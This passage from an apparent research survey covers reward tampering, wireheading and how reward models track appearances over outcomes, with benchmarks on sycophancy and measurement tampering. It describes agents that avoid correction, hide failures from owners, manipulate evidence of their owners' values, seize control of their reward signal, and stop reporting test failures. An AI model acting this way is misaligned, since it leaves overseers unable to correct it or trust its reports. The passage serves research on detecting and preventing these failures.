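Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's code, which gives an agent that has found the box a reason to do more than sit still and enjoy its reward. In a simplified case with only one alternative program, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact, because the box guarantees maximum reward as long as the program operating it survives. For the goal-seeking agent, they suggest that reaching safety might involve hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. They present these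 results as "statements" with "arguments", not as full theorems.

Daniel Dewey reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Hibbard (2011) recounts in *Model-based Utility Functions* that Dewey argued reinforcement-learning agents will alter their environments to get reward whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted. Dewey proposed a *value learner*, an agent that starts with many possible utility functions and weights them according to what it observes. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about the proposal, the agent scores each possible future using the weights it would hold if that future came about.

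A value learner doesn't try to maximise a reward signal, but it may have a reason to manipulate the evidence about its owner's values. Suppose it can get its owner to say "any result is fine", and its update rule takes the remark at face value. It then has a reason to elicit the remark, because futures in which the owner says it score well. A value learner avoids this problem only if its actions can't shift, on average, what it will conclude about its owner's values.

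### Goals defined on a learned model

Hibbard proposed defining utility on the agent's model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model built from observations, and because he cares about the dogs, he would avoid anything that made the model wrong.

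In his design, the agent learns the most probable model, q, from its history of actions and observations, h. The model contains variables that the agent doesn't observe. If z is one possible history of those variables, utility is

   u(h) = the sum over all z of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z).

This is still an estimate of utility, like the one that caused trouble when an assistant maximised a person's belief, but here h includes the agent's own actions. If the agent blocks its camera, its model takes the blocking into account when it estimates the state of the world from the camera's picture.

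Hibbard gives two examples in which an agent could use a "delusion box" to overwrite its inputs but does not. In the first, three true-or-false variables follow a fixed pattern, with a 1 percent chance of a break at each step. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly states the third. If it overwrote its inputs, it would miss the breaks and lose track of the pattern. In the second, the agent has to predict a variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. It scores 0.875 on average if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it uses the box.

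Both agents avoid delusion because they need accurate information to choose their next action. Hibbard points out that an agent in a fully predictable environment would gain nothing more from observing once it had learned the rules. Neither example includes another observer, so neither gives the agent a reason not to tamper with a display that only its owner looks at. Hibbard also acknowledges that two examples are not a proof about agents in general.

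The designer writes the goal before the agent's model exists, so the design also needs a way to connect the two. Hibbard suggests supplying specifications, such as a description and pictures of John Smith for the goal "John Smith is healthy", which the agent matches to structures in its model. He assumes that some algorithm can do the matching, which leaves the pointers problem unsolved. The model must also be accurate. Hibbard replies in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that agents with bad models have simpler problems than self-delusion, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

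*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) simulates a small world in which an agent can bring water to thirsty people. Harm depends on what happens to the recipient, such as whether clean water arrives in time, and not on any report of it. The construction still needs a witness, which may be a sensor, to make the recipient's state observable. Even when a designer defines a goal on the world state, the agent can only act on evidence about that state.

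### Tampering with the reward function and with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering by where it happens. *Reward-function tampering* changes the program that calculates the reward, or the feedback that trains it, as when a self-driving car rewrites its reward code. *Input tampering* leaves the program alone but gives it false information about the world, as when the car exploits a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination. Ring and Orseau's box is a device for input tampering.

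When a reward model is trained on human feedback, the same behavior can be both deception and tampering. For example, a robot hand that hovers between a camera and an object can mislead the rater into thinking it has grasped the object. When the rater's approval then goes into the training data, it also changes the reward model.

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which Friedl and colleagues later used to study honesty, to find out which incentives a design creates. They say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to the reward. Even with such a chain, the agent may not have the incentive, because the influence along the chain might be zero.

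The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement-learning agent sets both rewards to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

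The agent can instead judge every plan by its current reward function, which Everitt and colleagues call *current-RF optimization*. It then gains nothing directly by rewriting the function, because it judges the results by the current one. If such an agent foresees that a corrected function will change its later actions, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though the current function will govern all its later actions, it neither seeks nor avoids corrections. It passes the user while working, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

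Other designs make the agent try to learn what the user wants. In *direct learning*, the intended reward function is a hidden fact, and what the user says or does is evidence about it. The agent in the grid goes to a trustworthy user as soon as possible. A *counterfactual* agent works out which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, and pursues that one. In both designs, the agent can't gain by changing the reward function it is trying to learn, but it may still have an incentive to learn it sooner. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

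None of these designs by itself prevents input tampering. In a version of the grid where the reward depends on what the agent's camera shows, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. A reward function based on the entire history could be written to give no reward after such a move, but writing it may be as hard as programming the right behaviour directly. Hibbard's alternative is to make the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the state instead of its camera input.

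| Design | Incentive it removes | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current reward function, ignoring future changes | To change the reward function or to protect it | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and pays only for world states |
| Current reward function, foreseeing changes | To change it, but not to protect it from correction | The same, and the function gives no information about how the world will change |
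| Direct learning | To make the user's feedback misleading | The designer has correctly specified how feedback relates to what the user wants |
| Counterfactual reward function | To change what the agent will pursue | The agent can learn what the user would have done under the safe policy |
| Reward based on the agent's beliefs | To feed the reward function false input | The reward function can read those beliefs correctly, and they include progress on the task |

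The assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. If other people can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. A direct learner that expects feedback from a roughly rational user may misread feedback that it has corrupted. The last row requires a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, which is the same task as the reporter's in the vault example, and nobody can yet guarantee it. If the function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can score well by getting into a state where it holds them.

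Everitt and colleagues show that some of the designs can be combined so that, under their assumptions, neither type of tampering is an instrumental goal. But an agent can still exploit a badly chosen reward function without tampering, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

They also note that an agent has less reason to tamper with an input that it needs for its own decisions. If it feeds the reward function false pictures and has to steer by the same pictures, it will steer worse. That disincentive disappears when the evaluator and the agent have different observations, which is normal in training on human feedback. In the 2017 robotics tasks, for example, only the rater relied on the video, so spoiling it would not have made the agent worse at controlling its body.

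### Why an agent that wants good outcomes may still hide failures

In the choice between working and altering the display, an agent with a goal about the outcome had no reason to alter anything. A small change to the example gives it one. Suppose the owner ends the attempt on seeing a failure, but the agent can always hide a failure and try once more, with the same chance of success. An open agent succeeds with probability 0.6. An agent that hides its first failure succeeds with probability

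   0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84.

The gain comes entirely from better outcomes. In deceptive inflation, the owner's mistaken estimate raises the policy's score, whereas here it only keeps the owner from intervening. With five hidden attempts, the agent would eventually succeed about 99 percent of the time.

Whether the agent does better by hiding a failure depends on how the owner would respond to it. If the owner would take over and finish the job 70 percent of the time, an agent that showed its failures would get the job done with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and would do better than one that hid them. This is why the best assistant in Emmons and colleagues' installation example turned logging on. An agent has an incentive to hide the failure if it thinks the owner would do worse than another attempt, or would stop for reasons that its goal leaves out. For example, the owner may want to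 stop because each failed attempt risks damaging the machine, but an agent whose goal is only that the program gets installed doesn't count that risk.

The rock-collecting agent that avoids its user is similar. Its reward depends on where rocks and diamonds are, not on how anything looks. It avoids the user because being corrected would mean fewer rocks in the goal area. An agent with a goal about outcomes therefore has no reason to deceive just to look good, but it still has a reason to deceive people who might interfere. Someone who catches an agent hiding a failure can't tell from that alone whether it was trying to look successful or to keep working without interference.

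### Whether trained agents seek reward

All of this theory assumes an agent with a known goal. Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement-learning agent as any agent that optimises its reward. They set aside whether training produces such an agent, which researchers disagree about.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward. They imagine a box whose screen shows a number for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent has to work out whether its reward depends on the number on the screen or the number the camera reads, and both hypotheses fit everything it has experienced so far.

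A capable agent can put a card with a high number in front of the camera to test whether the camera determines its reward. If the test is easy and the result is useful for planning, the agent has a reason to run it. The card raises the reward because the camera does determine it. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control the camera and stop anyone from taking that control away. Some risk of losing control always remains, so the agent could use almost any amount of resources to reduce that risk further.

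Training left a similar ambiguity in the SmartVault. Here the agent resolves it with its own test. It correctly learns where its reward comes from, but that source is the wrong thing for it to care about. The argument assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty to get reward, does not start with a strong bias towards the screen hypothesis, and can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it.

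In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against the idea that trained agents would want reward by default. The usual training methods use reward to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Those computations need not include any thought of reward. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those.

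Suppose the robot later becomes clever enough to see that it could press the button itself. It judges this plan by what it already cares about. Pressing the button would put no rubbish in the bin, and it would train the robot to press buttons in future. A robot that cares about putting rubbish in the bin has a reason to avoid this, much as someone may avoid trying an addictive drug because they foresee what it would do to them.

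Turner's robot reasons like the agent that judges plans by its current reward function and foresees how that function might change. If it refuses to tamper because tampering would change its goals, it may resist retraining for the same reason. So even if Turner is right, developers couldn't assume the robot would accept correction.

He seems right that reward doesn't automatically become a goal, but his argument doesn't show that reward-seeking is rare. If a policy happens to try tampering while exploring, training strengthens the tampering like any other rewarded behavior. A system that knows how developers train it could also score well by working out what they will reward, and training would then strengthen that way of thinking. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is strongest for systems that explicitly plan by predicting reward, because those systems are built with reward as their goal.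 For other systems the question is empirical, and the experiments on tampering by language models described later are more direct evidence than either argument.

### Agents that could satisfy their own needs

A small experiment from November 2026 shows why the behaviour an agent learns can differ from the behaviour its incentives favour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in simple grid worlds to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents got a reward of at most 1 for finishing, plus extra reward for satisfying three "needs": seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the extra reward at each step was the amount by which the drive fell.

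These rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so no agent could collect more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode. People have proposed bounded rewards like this to protect against extreme behaviour. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering, because it changes the needs used as inputs to the reward function but not the function itself.

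With the reset action, 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the action and 20 of 20 without it. The reset action was a useless shortcut, and it also cancelled the benefit of giving the agents needs. Under one training setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 succeeded when the agents had needs they could reset.

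The trained agents weren't maximising their reward. They earned about 0.7, although on each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then solving the task. They hadn't learned to rely on the reset action either. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and they pressed reset on 6 to 27 percent of steps, compared with the 14 percent expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Metoyer concludes that the algorithm failed to learn the task.

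A possible explanation is that an almost random agent hits reset often enough to collect most of the 0.75, and these frequent small rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer didn't test this. The result doesn't fit either side of the dispute neatly, because an ideal reward-maximiser would have solved the task, and these agents never acquired a stable goal to protect from tampering.

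Metoyer also charged the agents for each press in the first task:

| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task, of 20 | Share of steps spent pressing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. The jump in the table between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 fits this calculation. Metoyer had instead predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1.

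The experiment covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. The calculation showing that solving the task was still optimal was made after the results were in. Metoyer preregistered the predictions and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), replaced the hand-written needs with a reward chosen by an automated search for whatever helped agents learn. Adding a free reset action still cut the average success rate over training from 0.829 to 0.136. The search never included this shortcut, so it could not select against rewards vulnerable to it.

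The effect of the penalty agrees with the toy choice between working and altering the display, where a penalty above 0.35 would make an agent that cares only about the display prefer to work. Balogh shows more generally that a fixed penalty can be enough when the agent's possible gain is bounded, but no fixed penalty works if the gain can grow without limit. Metoyer's simulator penalized every press automatically. A developer would have to detect the tampering first, so a policy that could hide it would avoid the penalty.

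## How an experiment can separate outcomes from appearances

Analysing incentives can't establish what a particular reward model has learned. Its accuracy on ordinary data can't either, because in such data good work usually looks good. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the outcome and its appearance independently. The basic test takes four versions of one piece of work, one for each combination, and compares their scores. In an invented example, a reward model gives these scores:

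| | Looks good | Looks bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good outcome | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Bad outcome | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Improving only the outcome raises the score by 0.1, while improving only the appearance raises it by 0.6. This reward model mostly follows appearance, and it scores bad work that looks good 0.5 higher than good work that looks bad. An experimenter who had only the scores for good work that looks good (0.9) and bad work that looks bad (0.2) would see a gap of 0.7 but couldn't tell whether the outcome accounted for 0.1 of it, 0.6 of it or all of it.

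The effect of the outcome can depend on the appearance. For example, a reward model might give 0.9 to good work that looks good and 0.3 to everything else. Each effect would then average 0.3, but a better outcome would add 0.6 to work that looks good and nothing to work that looks bad. All four scores are therefore worth reporting. The sizes of the effects also depend on how much the experimenter changes the outcome and the appearance. A small blemish and a blank screen both make work look bad, but to very different degrees.

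### Two tests with every combination

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind, *RM-Bench*, for reward models that score text. For each of more than 1,300 prompts, they used language models to produce a right and a wrong response. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o put each response into three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and other formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

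The reward model with the highest overall score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, rated the right response higher in 89.0 percent of comparisons when that response had the richer style, 74.7 percent when both had the same style, and 46.6 percent when the wrong response had the richer style. Guessing would give 50 percent, so in the last condition style roughly cancelled out correctness. In that condition, accuracy fell to 28.4 percent on mathematics and 30.7 percent on programming, so style outweighed correctness in those subjects.

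One example is about Schrödinger's cat. Another reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19.

Reward models can also be biased against elaborate responses. A chat model called SOLAR, used as a reward model, preferred the correct response 57.5 percent of the time when that response had the richer style and 69.4 percent of the time when the incorrect one did. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise reports that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions to mathematics problems.

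The same test can also show that a reward depends on outcomes rather than appearances. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trained a small language model to produce answers that a stronger model would mistake for its own. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the stronger model claimed the answer, with no explicit term for correctness. To find out what affected the reward, the paper took 100 correct answers in each of four subjects and made three altered copies of each. One copy contained a minimal edit that made it wrong, such as changing "equals" to "does not equal" in a program. Another had a harmless opening line added, and the third had both changes.

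Making an answer wrong typically divided the probability by about 3.5 for commonsense questions and by about 70 for database queries. The opening line changed it by a factor of about 2 in every subject. This reward therefore followed correctness more than it followed the opening line, although a single line is a weak test of style. In mathematics and commonsense reasoning, the edit changed the final answer but not the working, so the stronger model may have been rejecting answers that contradicted the working, which it could detect without solving the problem.

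### Ruling out ignorance

A small outcome effect can mean that a reward model ignores the outcome or that it can't determine the outcome from its input. If its only input is an installation log, and a success and a hidden failure produce the same clean log, it has to give both the same score. Before concluding that the model ignores the outcome, the experimenter must show that the input contains information about which outcome occurred.

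The model must also be able to extract the information about outcomes from its inputs. Researchers can check this by training a second model of the same kind on the same inputs, but with true labels in place of the rater's judgements. If this model has an outcome effect of, say, 0.5 where the original has 0.1, the difference comes from the labels. If it also reaches only 0.1, the experiment provides no evidence that the original is appearance-tracking. Burns and colleagues made this sort of comparison with their ceiling model.

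*RM-Bench* includes a simpler check, accuracy when both responses have the same style. A reward model that does well there but badly when the wrong response has the richer style can detect errors but gives style too much weight. One that scores near 50 percent even with matched styles can't detect the errors, and its preferences may then depend on style alone. The best model's average over all nine comparisons was 54.5 percent for programming, so an inability to detect errors probably explains part of its poor results there.

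This check helps interpret a more recent experiment. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a public set of comparisons. They then trained it again with some comparisons weighted more and others less, choosing the weights to reduce the model's reliance on style.

| Which response has the richer style | Original training | After reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
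| The right one | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The wrong one | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The reweighting raised accuracy by about 14 points where style was misleading, lowered it by about 14 where style was helpful, and barely changed it where styles matched. It therefore changed how much style counted but left the model about as good at recognising errors as before. Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from losses on the same benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of misleading appearance.

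A reward model can ignore style and still not follow the outcome. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its result. Both gave nearly the same scores when the style changed but the meaning didn't. But one, from the Qwen family, penalised some invented reasoning but not reasoning that belonged to a different question. The other, from Skywork, had the reverse weakness.

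### Convincing answers that are wrong

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is mistaken. It is a natural place to look for appearance-tracking, because a user who holds a false belief will find agreement more convincing than correction. In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions, wrote prompts in which a user states one of them, and compared the reward model's scores for responses that agreed with the user and responses that corrected the user.

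The reward model scored the agreeing response above a brief correction 95 percent of the time. However, the brief corrections gave no reasons, while each agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar reward model. The comparison therefore covered only two of the four combinations of truth and persuasiveness, so it can't separate their effects. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false response higher 45 percent of the time.

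Ignorance might explain those 45 percent. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true, so the hardest were the ones that a model closely related to the reward model tended to rate as true. Two further comparisons suggest that ignorance isn't the whole explanation. In one, they put a request for truthful answers before the conversation that the reward model scored. The response it scored highest out of many was then truthful more often, so the reward model had some information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

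The other comparison was with an ideal selector that always picks a truthful response if there is one. With 4,096 responses to choose from, the ideal selector picked a false one for about 25 percent of the hardest misconceptions, because none were truthful, while the ordinary reward model picked a false one for about 75 percent. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model picked a false response when a truthful one was available.

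To find the source of the preference, Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 15,000 of the human comparisons used to train such reward models. They had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs and being truthful were both among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

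Counting agreement this way doesn't distinguish flattery from agreeing with someone who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two by having a language model label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on. They studied three sets of comparisons: HH-RLHF, in which Anthropic's paid raters imagined themselves as the user; Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, with raters from five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

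| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The HH-RLHF raters preferred agreement much less when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid than when it was contested, while Chatbot Arena's voters preferred it slightly more when the claim was invalid. So preference datasets don't all contain the same human taste for flattery, and the instructions and the choice of raters seem to matter a good deal.

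These are properties of the data, not of a trained reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement, but a reward model might still learn to reward agreement in general. Their labels also came from a language model. Its labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human graders in 92 percent of 299 cases.

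### Changing one attribute at a time

Comparing long responses with short ones, or cheerful ones with gloomy ones, can mislead because the responses usually differ in other ways too. Researchers can ask a language model to rewrite each response so that only one attribute changes, but language models also make unrequested changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting every response twice.

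They tested it on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors to the reviews that did. One of these got a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and, unasked, corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel costs 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again so that it started with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. For a response y that has the attribute, the effect is therefore

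   R(y rewritten twice) − R(y rewritten once),

which here is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so its unrequested corrections cancel. Across the whole set of reviews, the estimate stayed close to zero however many errors Reber and colleagues added, while the two simpler methods drifted further from it.

On several leading reward models, simply comparing longer and shorter responses gave a much larger effect for length than double rewriting did. Some of the well-known bias towards length may therefore come from the data used to measure it. This is also a reason for some caution about *RM-Bench*, whose concise responses are summaries of the detailed ones and may have lost some substance as well as length.

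Double rewriting works if the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes in both directions and those changes affect the reward by the same amount whatever the attribute's value. That is plausible for typing errors but less so for truth. If a language model writes more hesitantly when it has to state something false, the hesitation appears in only one of the two versions and doesn't cancel. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the same difficulty, that editing a relevant quality can also change irrelevant features.

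Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to study length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and asked people to judge 100 of the resulting pairs for each feature. Averaged over the five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. The four reward models tested chose the response with a list 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models and people disagreed in only about 15 percent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half. Language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic response about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

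A reward model that scores jargon higher than people do has learned a cue that matches neither the outcome nor the evaluators' judgments, so it isn't tracking appearances in the strict sense. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a possible origin for this cue in the training data, where raters had chosen the response with jargon in 54.4 percent of the pairs in which only one response had it. To distinguish such a cue from appearance-tracking, experimenters need the evaluators' own verdicts on the test cases, not just a list of superficial features.

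If the right and wrong responses in a test differ consistently in style, a reward model can pass by scoring style instead of outcomes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks for this in two ways. It trains a simple classifier on style features alone to see whether they are enough to identify the better responses. It also paraphrases the responses and tests whether the reward models' preferences stay the same.

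### Choosing unfamiliar cases

The test cases in which outcome and appearance differ should also be unlike those used in training. Suppose developers find that a reward model gives high scores to robot hands that hover near an object and only appear to grip it. They correct the labels and train the model again. If it now gives hovering hands low scores, it may have learned to detect whether the hand grips the object, or only to penalize that posture. Testing it on a different deception, such as a picture of a grasp placed in front of the lens, could distinguish these possibilities.

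Errors that experimenters plant can be too easy to detect. *RewardBench 2* (2025), another benchmark for reward models, compared false answers that a language model gave on its own with answers it gave when told to include subtle factual errors. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural errors. A test made only of planted errors may therefore make a reward model seem to track outcomes better than it does.

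Models that have found a way to look competent can provide harder cases. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), researchers gave language models questions with hints that leaked the answer. The models took the answer from the hint and then wrote plausible reasoning for it. Leading reward models often rated this reasoning higher than reasoning that had actually produced the answer. The final answer can be correct either way, so the test matters only to someone who cares how the model reached it.

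Another useful test is to make something look worse without changing whether it is true. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted four true statements into the reasoning that accompanied an answer. The insertions broke the flow of the text without changing the answer or the truth of anything in the reasoning, but every model acting as a judge became more likely to call the answer incorrect.

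### Testing what a policy does

An experimenter can test a reward model by having it score four versions of a result, but a policy produces actions, so the experimenter has to give it a choice, for example between a good result that will look bad and a bad result that will look good. The policy also has to be able to achieve the good result. Otherwise, the experimenter can't tell whether it chose the bad result for its appearance or was unable to achieve the good one. In a test with 15 famous poems, Sharma and colleagues first confirmed that each assistant could name the poet, then asked it to analyse the poem in a prompt that credited someone else. The assistants often repeated the user's mistake without correcting it.

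Three further tests work for both reward models and policies, though they reveal different things about each.

The experimenter can change what the evaluator sees while keeping the outcome fixed, for example by adding a camera or removing an error message from the log. A reward model that tracks outcomes should give the same score in both cases, provided it has access to the full record and to what the evaluator will see. A policy that tracks outcomes should work the same way whether or not anyone will see a failure. A change in the policy's behaviour is ambiguous, however, because the policy may only be trying to avoid interference. The experimenter can remove this motive by ensuring that the evaluator can't intervene and telling the policy so.

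An experiment can reveal the outcome after people have judged the work. Suppose raters approve 100 repairs from videos, and an inspection a month later finds that 20 have failed. If a reward model trained on such approvals had already given those 20 lower scores than the other 80, its scores contained information about the outcome that the raters' verdicts didn't. To test a policy, the experimenter can announce before some jobs that payment will depend on the later inspection. A policy that works carefully only on those jobs is responding to how people will evaluate it.

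*Comparing an easy measurement with a laborious one.* A few visible tests of a program take little effort to produce, and a large hidden set takes much more. When the two give different results, a reward model's scores will match one or the other, and a policy may write code that passes only the visible tests. Researchers have built datasets around measurements that can be tampered with, mainly to study what models represent internally.

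An experiment can also vary the source of the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote pairs of grading instructions for an automated judge. One set in each pair emphasised a value such as supportiveness, and the other played it down. After 1,000 steps of training, a small language model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised the value. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

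The effect is larger when the reward is a change in someone's belief. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded language models for shifting a simulated listener's belief and counted fabricated claims separately. With a stubborn listener, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for a larger one, which looks like an improvement in persuasion. But in one set of test games, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, an increase the reward alone would not have shown.

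A policy may keep misreporting even after its developers have corrected the reward, because trial and error can't strengthen an action that the policy never tries. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) compared programming models rewarded according to actual test results with models rewarded according to the tests they claimed to have passed. Once a model had stopped reporting failures altogether, reward alone didn't make its reports match the true results.

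### Dependence on a known answer

Each of these tests requires the experimenter to know something that the evaluator didn't. An experimenter who knows the correct answers can also check whether a judge more often accepts wrong solutions or rejects right ones, which can't be seen from overall accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with correct answers in 20 combinations of model, subject and format. In 14 of them, at least 70 percent of the mistakes came from accepting a wrong solution. Those mistakes are more harmful in training because they reward bad work.

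The experimenter's own measurement can also be wrong. In one run of the experiment on imitating a stronger model, the student learned to imitate GPT-5 Mini on school mathematics. During training, the proportion of answers that GPT-5 Mini claimed as its own rose from 84.9 to 88.0 percent, while the student's measured accuracy fell from 55.7 to 33.1 percent. The student had begun to write its final answers in a mathematical notation that the checking program didn't accept, so the program marked answers wrong because of their notation. The result could be mistaken for a model learning to impress its evaluator at the expense of the truth.

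Simulators, unit tests and answer keys let researchers know more about outcomes than the evaluator does. Sharma and colleagues created this gap with human raters by asking them to judge the misconceptions without internet access. Researchers hope the gap resembles a future one in which nobody can check the work, but the results apply directly only to tasks that the experimenters can check. A reward model that simulated the experimenters, as a reporter might simulate an ideal observer of the SmartVault, would pass every test they could set.

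## Looking inside the model for what it knows about the outcome

Examining a reward model's internal calculations might reveal that it simulates the experimenters, even if testing its scores can't. Like the SmartVault's predictor, a system that predicts a falsified measurement may have computed both what really happened and how the measurement went wrong.

A language model can predict what people will observe without representing the outcome itself. Suppose a short computer program puts a diamond in a list, removes it, and replaces the display command with one that always prints "Diamond". To predict the printout, the model has to account for the replaced command, but it doesn't need to track the diamond, because the printout would be the same whether or not the diamond was there. If the program instead swaps items in and out of the list to fool a hardness test, the model is more likely to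 predict the result by tracking the list's contents. Its internal calculations would then include the fact that the diamond is gone.

### Four datasets of falsified measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a model contains such information and whether anyone can extract it. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and the true outcome. Detection methods can use the texts and measurements, but the experimenters give them the true outcomes only for a set of easy examples.

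| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | A program in which a "protector" and a "robber" change a list | The list's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and its printed contents | Whether a diamond is still in the list |
| Generated stories | An AI system's plan for making a profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records | Whether the system makes its target |
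| Text properties | A passage with rules for rewriting it | Whether the rewritten passage has each of three properties | Whether the original passage meets a certain condition |
| Function correctness | A program with its description and tests | Whether it passes each test | Whether the program is correct |

The easy examples form the *trusted* set, in which the measurements always match the outcome. For the programming task, these are functions of four lines or fewer. The *untrusted* set is broader and includes falsified measurements. An untrusted example whose measurements all look good is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it is bad. One fake positive is a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first. It passes both of its tests because they check only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

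The score is an AUROC, as for Robometer. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive ranks above a randomly chosen fake one. It covers only examples that look good, so a method can't score high by reading the measurements.

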